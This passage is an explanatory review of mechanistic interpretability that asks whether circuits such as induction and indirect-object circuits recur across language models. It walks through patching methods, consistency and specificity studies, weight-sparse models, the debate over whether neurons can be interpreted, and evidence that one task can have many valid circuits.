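# Circuit universality: whether different language models compute in the same way, and what that means for relying on circuit findings

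## What a circuit is and what universality claims

Circuit universality is the claim that separately trained neural networks develop the same internal mechanisms. It comes from mechanistic interpretability, a field whose researchers study the numbers inside a trained model to try to work out the steps that lead from its input to its output. Many of their findings are circuits, which are small sets of a model's parts that together carry out a recognisable task, such as continuing a phrase that appeared earlier in the text.

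Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) ask, in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, whether two teams using the same model design and training data would end up with the same attention heads, the parts that matter most in known circuits. They may not, because training starts from random numbers, millions or billions of them, and adjusts them little by little until the model predicts text well. A second run from a different random start (a refit) usually produces a model that predicts about as well as the first, but the two models may not arrive at their predictions in the same way.

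Bali and colleagues give a medical example. Suppose a team trains a model on data about a disease and finds a circuit behind its diagnoses. Before treating that circuit as an account of the disease, the team should check that it reappears when they retrain the model from other random initializations. If it doesn't, it may be an accident of one training run.

### The parts of a transformer

The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants are transformers. A transformer takes text and gives a probability for every possible next token. Tokens can be whole words or fragments of words. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the surname Dursley, which splits into three tokens, "D", "urs" and "ley".

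The model first replaces each token with a list of numbers, its embedding. From then on, each position in the text has its own list of numbers, the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself, while every other part of the model reads from it and adds its output back. The list is hundreds of numbers long in small models and can run to tens of thousands in large ones.

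Two kinds of component do the reading and adding. They sit in layers, and a typical layer has several attention heads working side by side, followed by one MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron). If we leave aside a rescaling step, the stream grows by plain addition, so at any position:

final stream = embedding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP blocks

The model turns the final stream at the last position into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit has a higher probability of coming next.

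Attention heads move information from one position to another. For each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value from the residual stream, each a short list of numbers. It compares the query at the current position (q) with the key at that position and each earlier one (kⱼ) by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. It then converts these match scores into weights that sum to one, with the weight on position j proportional to exp(q·kⱼ/√d), where d is the length of the query and key lists. It mixes the values in those proportions and, after one more multiplication, adds the result to the stream at the current position. Queries and keys determine which positions a head reads from, and values determine what it carries over. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two operations are separable, which is a large part of why heads can be studied one at a time.

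An MLP block processes each position separately. It expands the stream's list into a longer one, typically four times as long, applies a simple non-linear rule to every entry (the original transformer set negative entries to zero), and shrinks the result back to the stream's length. The entries of the longer list are the block's neurons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that roughly speaking, heads route and combine information across the text, while MLP blocks often transform it and retrieve facts.

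Since every component adds to the same stream, its output can affect any later component, even one many layers away. The model therefore forms a graph in which the components are nodes, and an edge runs from one component to another if the first's output can feed into the second. GPT-2-small, a 2019 model used in much circuit research, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, for a total of 156 components. By the same count, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) gives 234 components for Google's Gemma 2 2B and 1,188 for Alibaba's Qwen3 4B.

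A circuit is a sparse subgraph of this graph, consisting of a few nodes and the edges between them, that accounts for the model's behaviour on some task. The nodes are usually heads and MLP blocks, but researchers sometimes choose finer ones, such as single neurons.

### Removing and swapping components

A head's attention weights show which positions in the text it reads from, but not whether the model's answer depends on the information it takes from them. To test that, researchers change the model's internal activity while it runs and check whether the output changes.

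The simplest interference is ablation, which removes a component's contribution. In zero ablation, the researcher replaces the component's activation (the numbers it produces on a given input) with zeros. In mean ablation, the researcher replaces it with its average over many inputs. If the model then fails at the task, the component mattered. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, find mean ablation slightly better grounded, because zero has no special meaning for an activation. But Rai and colleagues cite the example of a component whose activations all lie on a circle, so that their average is the centre, a value the component never produces. When a model fails after such a replacement, the cause may be that later layers received input unlike any they received in training.

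Ablation is also blunt. Given "The Colosseum is in", a model answers "Rome", and on the way its activations reflect that the text is English, that the sentence states a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Removing a component that deals with any of these can spoil the answer. Activation patching is more selective, because it replaces a component's activation with the one that the same component produced on a different, carefully chosen input. The procedure takes three runs:

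1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Colosseum is in" and favours "Rome".
2. In the corrupted run, it reads "The Louvre is in" and favours "Paris". The researcher saves the activations.
3. In the patched run, the model reads the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the saved one from the Louvre prompt.

Researchers usually measure a component's effect by how much patching changes the difference between the two logits, "Rome" minus "Paris". If the difference is 4 in the clean run and 1 in the patched run, the component's effect is 3. Both prompts are English sentences about the location of a landmark, so a component that responds only to those shared features has nearly the same activation on each, and swapping it changes little. Changing the second prompt isolates a different property. If the saved activations come from the Colosseum sentence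 in Italian, patching identifies the components that track the language of the text.

Researchers can also do the swap the other way, placing clean activations into the corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two directions test different things. Corrupting one component of a clean run shows whether the behaviour needs that component, while restoring one component of a corrupted run shows whether it is enough to bring the behaviour back. Suppose two heads feed a third, and either one is sufficient. Corrupting just one changes nothing, because the other still supplies what the third head needs, so a researcher who tried only this direction would miss both. If the third head needs both inputs, restoring just one does not bring the behaviour back, and a researcher who tried only restoring would miss both.

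A refinement called path patching lets the replaced activation reach only one chosen later component, which tests a single edge of the graph. To find a circuit, researchers typically patch each component in the model one at a time, keep those with large effects, then use path patching to see which of these feed into which others. To confirm the proposed circuit, they corrupt everything outside it at once and check that the model still produces the behaviour. These results apply only to the prompts in the experiment; patching on prompts about landmarks doesn't show how the model handles other kinds of fact.

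### One circuit, step by step

The best-known circuit in language models is the induction circuit, which Elhage and colleagues worked out in a small transformer with two attention layers and no MLP blocks. It consists of two attention heads in different layers, which together predict B after text of the form "A B ... A". For example, in "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D", the token "urs" followed "D" earlier, so the circuit makes "urs" the likely next token.

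1. The first is a previous-token head. At every position it reads from the position just before and writes information about that earlier token into the stream. After this step the stream at the first "urs" holds two facts: that the token here is "urs", and that the preceding token was "D".
2. The second is the induction head, in a later layer. At the final "D", its query encodes the current token, "D". Its keys draw on what the previous-token head wrote, so the key at "urs" also encodes "D". Query and key match, and the induction head puts its attention weight on "urs".
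3. The value at that position carries the identity of the token there. The induction head adds it to the stream at the final "D", and the logit of "urs" rises.

The circuit needs two layers because its keys describe the token before each position instead of the token at that position. A head in the first layer has access only to the embeddings. It could match the final "D" with the earlier "D", but it would then read from the earlier "D" itself instead of the token after it.

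Patching can test this account. The clean prompt is the Dursley sentence, and the corrupted prompt is the same sentence with the first "D" changed to "K". In the corrupted run, the previous-token head writes "K" at the position of "urs". If the account is right, copying that one activation into the clean run stops the induction head from finding a match and lowers the logit of "urs". Path patching can then confirm that this effect passes through the induction head's keys.

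The procedure does not depend on which tokens A and B are. Elhage and colleagues fed their model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, and the induction heads still attended to the right positions, even though the statistics of ordinary language could not have helped. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses this test to define an induction head as any head that, on a repeated random sequence, attends to the token that followed the current one last time and raises that token's logit.

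That definition describes what a head does, which models can implement in more than one way. In some transformers, the residual stream also holds each token's position. An earlier head can then find the previous "D" and copy its position to the final "D", and the induction head can shift that position forward by one and attend to the token there. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of this second mechanism in GPT-2. With either mechanism, the induction head attends to "urs" and the model predicts "urs", so neither the output nor that head's attention weights show which mechanism a model uses. Anyone who claims that two models contain "the same circuit" therefore has to specify whether they mean the same behaviour or the same mechanism.

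### Three claims about neural networks

The idea that circuits recur across models is older than research on circuits in language models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied networks that classify photographs, mainly InceptionV1, and made three claims.

The first claim is that features are the basic units of a neural network. A feature is a direction in the network's activations, often a single neuron, that responds to a recognisable property of the input, such as a curve or a dog's head. The second claim is that the connections between features form circuits, which people can understand as meaningful procedures. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 detects cars by combining window detectors in the upper part of its field with wheel detectors in the lower part. The third claim, universality, is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

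Olah and colleagues called all three claims speculative. They compared them with three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, about how cells form, turned out to be badly wrong. They said that to establish their own third claim, universality, researchers would have to characterise particular features and show that the same features, not merely correlated ones, form in many models. For example, a detector of fur and a detector of dogs' bodies are different features, even though they fire on many of the same pictures. Researchers would then have to show that the same pattern of weights connects the features in each model.

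Olah and colleagues thought research on circuits could continue if universality failed, but not if either of the other two claims did. Universality still determines what kind of research makes sense. They imagined a world where every species had cells with entirely different contents. Biologists there would have little reason to study cells in general, and would study only a few species that mattered to them. If universality holds in its strongest form, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features", identifying each part once and recognising it in every later model. If it is mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a handful of models of particular importance to society, and hope that those models stop changing every year. Olah and colleagues also allowed for intermediate cases, where some lessons carry over and researchers must learn others afresh for each model.

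When Elhage and colleagues published their analysis of small transformers in 2021, they knew of no earlier project on language models comparable to the one on vision. The nodes of a circuit had been features, but in transformers they came to include whole components such as attention heads. The universality claim was also extended to language models, where it mattered more because so much of the detailed work used toy or small models. If circuits are universal, as Rai and colleagues explain, what researchers learn from a small model applies to the large ones that people use. Otherwise, they have to investigate each model separately, task by task.

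Sawant and Krejčí (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that without universality the effort to understand large language models would be practically doomed, since every network could have its own procedure for every task. That claim is too strong, because a circuit in a widely used model is worth knowing even if no other model shares it. Without universality, researchers would lose the labour saved by applying findings from one model to the next. The size of that loss depends on how much has to match between models, so later authors have split the universality claim into a strong and a weak version. Bali and colleagues connect circuits to safety, calling their robustness across refits a prerequisite for scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems on work that people cannot fully judge.

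## Whether sparse circuits match functions people can understand

A circuit is sparse by definition, but a short list of parts doesn't explain how the model does the task. Researchers who present a circuit often claim together that a few parts of the model are enough for the task, that the model depends on those parts for this task in particular, and that people can describe what the parts do. Each claim needs its own evidence. Separating them also matters for universality, because two models can share a list of important parts without sharing any procedure that a person could state.

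### Tests of a circuit

A circuit is sufficient if the model still does the task when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Its faithfulness is how closely the model's output under that ablation matches the full model's. To test whether the circuit is necessary, researchers ablate only the circuit and check whether the model fails at the task.

When a model has redundant parts, a circuit can be sufficient for a task without being necessary. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) imagine a model with two identical sub-circuits, either of which gives the right answer. Each is perfectly faithful when run alone, but a researcher who found only one would miss the other. Wang and colleagues therefore also test for completeness, meaning that the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task. If it does, removing the same components from the circuit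 and from the full model should reduce the performance of both by about the same amount. They also test for minimality, meaning that the circuit contains no parts irrelevant to the task.

Li and Subramani propose two more criteria, consistency and specificity. Consistency means the same parts recur from one example of a task to the next. If the circuit behind "47 + 63" shares few parts with the circuits behind other sums, no single "addition circuit" describes how the model adds. Specificity means removing a task's circuit harms that task more than it harms others. A part can be necessary for a task without being specific to it. GPT-2-small needs its first MLP block to work out who receives an object in a sentence, but this early block processes every input, so removing it would probably spoil most other tasks as well.

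A circuit could pass all of these tests and still be too hard for people to understand. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) uses circuit size as its main measure of interpretability, but describes size as only a proxy. A more direct test of whether people understand a circuit is whether they can predict how the model will behave on inputs that weren't used to find the circuit.

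### The indirect object circuit

In the classic positive case, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2-small, a model from 2019. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". On 100,000 such sentences, built from 15 templates, GPT-2-small gave the right name a higher probability than the other one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

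A person could solve the task by listing the names, discarding any that occurs twice and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues started from the output, used path patching to work backwards, and found 26 attention heads in seven classes that carry out roughly this procedure:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John". Induction heads attend to "went", the token after it, by matching what previous-token heads wrote there. Both kinds of head pass on the position of the earlier "John" and signal that the name is a repeat.
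2. At the final token, "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) read this information from the second "John". They add it to the stream, where it changes the queries of later heads so that they attend less to "John".
3. Name mover heads, also at "to", attend to the remaining name and raise the logit of "Mary".

The other two classes of heads don't fit the procedure. Negative name mover heads lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues suspect that this is a hedge that reduces the model's loss when it is wrong. Backup name mover heads normally don't supply the answer, but they start to if a researcher removes the name mover heads.

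Wang and colleagues checked several of these labels with separate experiments. For the name movers, they calculated what each head would output if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also showed that the S-inhibition heads carry two signals, the identity of the repeated name and its position, and that the position signal matters more.

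The circuit did well on faithfulness. Running alone, it came within 0.46 of the model's logit difference, which is 87% of full performance. It did less well on completeness. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once, the model's logit difference fell by only 5%, which is how they discovered the backups. They then searched for the sets of heads whose removal would most clearly separate the circuit from the full model. Some sets left the two 3.09 apart, nearly as much as the model's original logit difference, so the circuit was missing parts of the model that help do the task.

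A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model, making it more faithful than the 26-head version. But removing random sets of heads easily showed that it was incomplete, so a researcher who judged by faithfulness alone would have chosen the poorer explanation.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to make a prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, repeating both names should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When they added another mention of John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

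It is doubtful that the example generalises far. Wang and colleagues chose the task partly because it has a simple solution that people can state. They also left the MLP blocks out of their analysis, although the model could not do the task at all once they removed every MLP block after the first. The circuit therefore gives a readable account of how attention heads route names, but the larger computation they belong to remained unexplained.

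### Six tasks and five models

Li and Subramani tested whether circuits found by automated methods are consistent and specific. Their tasks were two-digit addition, evaluating Boolean expressions such as "true and (false or true)", IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of school science questions. They used two versions of Gemma 2 2B, two of Llama 3.2 3B, and Qwen3 4B.

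Patching every component separately would take too long at this scale, so the researchers used two methods that estimate all the effects together. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) multiplies the difference between each component's activations on the clean and corrupted inputs by how sensitive the model's answer is to that component's activation, averaging the sensitivity over several points between the two inputs. Relevance patching (RelP) computes a similar product but replaces the ordinary measure of sensitivity with one designed to preserve the total credit as it passes back through the layers.

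For each of 1,000 examples of a task, Li and Subramani took the highest-scoring 10% of nodes as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the nodes that appeared in at least half of the example circuits. They did this once with attention heads and MLP blocks as the nodes, and once with individual MLP neurons. Each model has between 229,376 and 350,208 of these neurons.

Reuse, their measure of consistency, is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. If an example's circuit has 24 components and 21 of them are in the task's circuit, its reuse is 87.5%. To measure necessity, they removed the task's circuit, compared the resulting accuracy with the accuracy after removing a random set of the same size, and divided the difference by the model's normal accuracy. For specificity they used a gap in percentage points:

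specificity gap = accuracy lost on a task when its own circuit is missing − average accuracy lost on that task when another task's circuit is missing

If removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and removing another task's circuit lowers it by 55 points on average, the gap is 5 points. A gap near zero means that removing another task's circuit hurts addition about as much, on average, as removing the addition circuit.

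| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Neither components nor neurons give a circuit that is both consistent across examples and specific to a task. The same components recur across examples, but they are barely specific to the task. Removing a task's neuron circuit damages that task far more than others, but few neurons recur from one example to the next. Li and Subramani found the same pattern when they repeated the experiments with mean ablation instead of zero ablation.

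The make-up of the component circuits helps explain why they are so unspecific. In Gemma 2 2B, an average EAP-IG circuit for an addition problem contained 23.7 of the model's 26 MLP blocks and only 0.3 of its 208 attention heads. Removing nearly all of a model's MLP blocks will harm its performance on almost any task. The measure of necessity is also less reliable here, because too few blocks remain outside the circuit to form a random set with the same composition. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits of all six tasks. Of these, 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One of the heads sent most of its attention to the marker at the beginning of the text, a common pattern in heads that are contributing nothing.

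Setting aside these shared components revealed a task-specific mechanism only for addition. When Li and Subramani ablated only the components exclusive to one task's circuit, performance on other tasks generally fell about as much as performance on that task. For addition, though, the exclusive components accounted for 95% of the model's accuracy, while removing them reduced accuracy on the other tasks by 25%.

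The result also depends on the method. Li and Subramani measured the overlap of two circuits with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of nodes they share by the total number of distinct nodes across the two. It ranges from 0 for no shared nodes to 1 for identical circuits. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons. Two EAP-IG component circuits for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. Either at least one method picks out the wrong parts, or a model can have several valid circuits for one task.

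Unexpectedly, removing the neuron-level circuit for IOI left accuracy on the task unchanged. Li and Subramani looked for the reason in Gemma 2 2B using a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Removing the 256 features that IOI sentences had in common did not hurt performance, but removing each sentence's own highest-scoring features cut the probability of the correct name by a factor of more than 100,000. They concluded that the common features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from sentence to sentence. The rule "give the name that occurs once" may well describe what the heads do in every sentence, but no fixed set of features corresponds to it.

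Using features instead of neurons did not solve the larger problem either. In Gemma 2 2B, feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only a little more consistent, with a mean reuse of 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons. Li and Subramani point out that their tasks need only short answers and that their largest model has 4 billion parameters. Bigger models might have the capacity for circuits that are both consistent and specific.

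### Models trained to have simple circuits

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained models to have simpler circuits. A model's weights are the trained numbers that connect its parts, and in an ordinary, "dense" transformer almost all of them are nonzero. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, which made the model less likely to spread one concept over many entries.

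The sparse models were trained on Python code and tested on 20 tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. An algorithm extracted each circuit by deleting as many nodes as it could while keeping the error on the task low. The nodes were as small as single neurons and single entries of the residual stream. For the same error, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code about as well overall. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

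One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP block, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, while another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. At the end of the string, the head finds the opening mark, copies its type and predicts the matching one.

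Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a high average indicates that one list sits inside another. If this account is right, the model should close a very long nested list with too few brackets, because the length lowers the average. It should also close a simple list with too many brackets when a comment before the list contains unmatched brackets, because they raise the average. Gao and colleagues tested both predictions, and the model made both mistakes. Dense models of similar ability also made the first mistake. The successful predictions are better evidence that people understand the circuit than its size is. The shared mistake hints that sparse and dense models may solve the problem in similar ways, though two models can make the same mistake for different reasons.

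Gao and colleagues analysed three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. In circuits for harder tasks, many nodes still serve more than one function. Weight-sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of equal ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them to match the leading systems. They also trained "bridges" that map between the activations of a sparse model and those of a dense one. They could change which quotation mark the dense model predicted by changing the sparse model's signal for the type of mark, but they call this work preliminary.

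Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main result on simple English stories and then asked whether the deletion algorithm finds existing circuits or creates new ones. In one experiment, the model was given a nonsensical task in which it had to predict "is" after a clause about a man and "when" after a clause about a woman. The algorithm found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". A reader's comment on Drori's post offers a likely explanation. With so many parts to choose from, a search can produce nearly any behaviour by deleting the parts whose effects would have cancelled out the desired answer.

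A second experiment used sentences in which a pronoun refers to the first of two people. In the examples used to find the circuit, the two were always a man and a woman, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun either by matching the gender of the first name or by taking the opposite of the second. The full model evidently matched the first name, since it still averaged 81% on the correct pronoun when both people had the same gender. Drori ran the algorithm 100 times from different random starts. Of the 77 runs that reached the target error, many produced circuits that scored close to zero on same-gender sentences, as they would if they took the opposite of the second name. These circuits misrepresented the model even though they were small and performed well on the task.

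Drori criticizes the deletion algorithm and leaves open whether sparse training itself makes models easier to understand. Drori also mostly used zero ablation, which gave smaller circuits, while Gao and colleagues used mean ablation. The criticism applies less to the bracket circuit than to the others, because Gao and colleagues confirmed its predictions on the model with nothing deleted. The problem can also affect cross-layer transcoders, a popular tool that replaces a model's MLP blocks with more readable substitutes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that, in a toy model whose true circuit was known, the tool could turn a computation of several steps into a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same answers.

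### The case for ordinary neurons

The models people use are dense, and for years most researchers thought their neurons were unreadable. Many neurons seemed to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things. A well-known example, in the image classifier InceptionV1, fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts on the same neurons. If that is right, researchers have to separate the concepts before they can interpret the activations, and sparse autoencoders are designed to do this.

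In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence. Cammarata co-wrote the 2020 paper that proposed the universality claim, and now works at Goodfire, a startup that sells interpretability products and so has a commercial interest in the answer. According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review report, he now holds that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. He thinks other apparent mixtures result from gradual growth. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

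Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as two "poles". In a preliminary audit of the model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as a single concept. The second choice matters a lot because a broad enough description can make almost any collection look like one concept.

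His colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) followed with more formal tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides its MLP blocks into many sub-networks ("experts") and sends each token to only a few of them. When they zeroed the weakest 92.2% of expert activations on each token, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and gave the descriptions to another model. Using only a neuron's description, that model distinguished passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It also estimated the neuron's strong activations token by token, well enough to undo 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.

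The 95% figure is the less impressive of the two, because a description such as "text about Colorado" would separate most relevant passages from random ones even if it missed exactly what activates the neuron. Token-by-token simulation is a harder test, since a vague description gives poor estimates, but the test covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

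Some support has come from outside Goodfire. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits built from neurons can be as sparse as circuits built from autoencoder features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires both for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the author of a Gospel. The questions seem unrelated, but the neuron adds the token "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Shone and Dunlap (2026) also report, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, that selected neurons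 detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose.

Critics doubt that this amounts to understanding models. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises the question of which prompts researchers use. One purpose of this research is to anticipate behaviour nobody has seen yet, but a neuron that looks simple on ordinary text may behave differently in unusual situations.

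The most concrete challenge, on sparsity, comes from *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), which measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token for their loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Goodfire's own figure of 7.8% also leaves out its model's "shared expert", which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule.

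### How much sparsity explains

A small percentage of a very large model can still be far more than a person can take in. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, rewritten as about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. Deleting the least influential 70% of the connections barely affected its predictions, but the connections that helped the model still outnumbered its original parameters. The strongest connections were also not always informative. For example, the largest one from the token "IN" to the output favoured "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

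Li and Subramani found low reuse, meaning that a task draws on different neurons from one example to the next. This difficulty remains even if a person can describe what one neuron does, as Goodfire claims. A neuron tied to one name, such as the one that adds "John", can be easy to describe and still play no part in sentences about anyone else. Someone could then trace a single answer through neurons that all make sense and still have no general account of how the model performs the task.

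What a sparse circuit can explain therefore depends on the unit of analysis. Neurons are the better choice for explaining one particular output, or for finding parts whose removal affects one task more than others. Whole MLP blocks are too coarse for either, and a circuit made up mostly of them reveals little beyond the parts the model needs for every task. Attention heads have given the clearest accounts of a general procedure, as in IOI, but only where the procedure mostly moves information around and researchers have tested each head's function separately. People can follow the small, very fine-grained circuits in weight-sparse models from input to output, but so far only in small models and on simple tasks.

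Two models' component circuits may look similar only because both models rely on their MLP blocks for every task. Researchers comparing neuron circuits need to know how much a circuit varies between prompts within one model before they can attribute a difference to the models themselves.

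## Whether a model has one circuit per task

Anyone who compares the circuits of two models assumes that each model has one circuit for the task and that the discovery method finds it. If the method returns different circuits when researchers run it twice on the same model, a difference between two models' circuits may come from the method instead of the models.

The assumption that a model has one circuit per task can fail in two ways. The model may do the task in one way, but many different subgraphs pass the tests for being its circuit. Or what people call one task may include examples that the model handles in different ways. Researchers find differing circuits in both cases, but the differences reveal something about the model only in the second.

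### Many explanations of one network

Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if the data allow only one value for it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to explanations of neural networks. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the agreed standards. Non-identifiability means that incompatible explanations meet them equally well. These explanations might attribute different algorithms to the network or place the same algorithm in different neurons. More data would not help, because the explanations would all still meet the standards.

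Méloux and colleagues worked with networks small enough to check exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit in this network on its own, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. Then they tried to interpret each circuit by assigning a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each neuron in a way that fitted its activations. On average, 536 assignments worked for each circuit, or about 45,500 in total. They also started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that responded to interventions exactly as an algorithm's steps would. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

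When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once lowered the number. Choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation.

These are toy networks, and the circuits only had to be sufficient, so some of the 85 might fail a test of whether the full network depends on them. Méloux and colleagues point out that uniqueness may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control what a network does. It does matter for comparing networks, because a researcher could pick different explanations for two networks even when the same set of explanations is valid for both.

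### Repeated searches in language models

Researchers can't check every circuit in a language model, but they can repeat the search and compare the results. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this with EAP-IG, the fast method that estimates the effects of all components or edges together. They tested GPT-2-small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on three simple language tasks. For each task, they made 100 new datasets by drawing examples at random from the original, allowing repeats, and used each one to extract a circuit. The average overlap between two of these circuits (Jaccard index) was 0.561. It was about 0.8 when they generated new examples or paraphrased the prompts.

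Part of the variation comes from the model. Even when the researchers measured each edge's effect exactly in GPT-2-small, the effect varied from input to input, with a standard deviation often close to half its average. A faster approximation increased this variation. The final step, which keeps only the highest-scoring edges, can then turn small changes in scores into large changes in the circuit. The study distinguishes this instability, which better estimates or more examples might reduce, from non-identifiability, which would remain even with unlimited data.

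In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for alternative IOI circuits in GPT-2 by penalising the search for reusing edges it had already chosen. Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each chose the right name every time but shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of their combined edges. In 20 searches without the penalty, the circuits averaged 987 edges, but only 20 edges appeared in all of them.

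Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains several mechanisms for the task, all of them active in normal use. Some of their results fit this conclusion poorly. Deleting either of the two circuits reduced accuracy to about 46%, roughly chance, although more than 90% of the other circuit's edges were still in place. A core of just 11 edges shared by the circuits reached over 90% accuracy alone, and three of those edges reached 86.7%.

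The amount of overlap also depends on what the circuit has to reproduce. With the Edge Pruning method, the least similar pair of IOI circuits had an overlap of 0.064 when the circuits only had to choose the right name, and 0.340 when they had to match the model's probabilities for every next token. More subgraphs can choose between two names than can reproduce the whole output.

Results for smaller sets of parts are mixed. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) used two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from him to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced the activations of every subset with those from the first step alone. For many questions, two subsets with no neuron in common could each make the model prefer the answer to the first step over the final answer. Replacing all 12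 neurons had this effect in 28 cases. Such separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident of its answer and in 4 of the 13 where it was more confident. Yavuz chose the dividing line between less and more confident cases after looking at some of the results.

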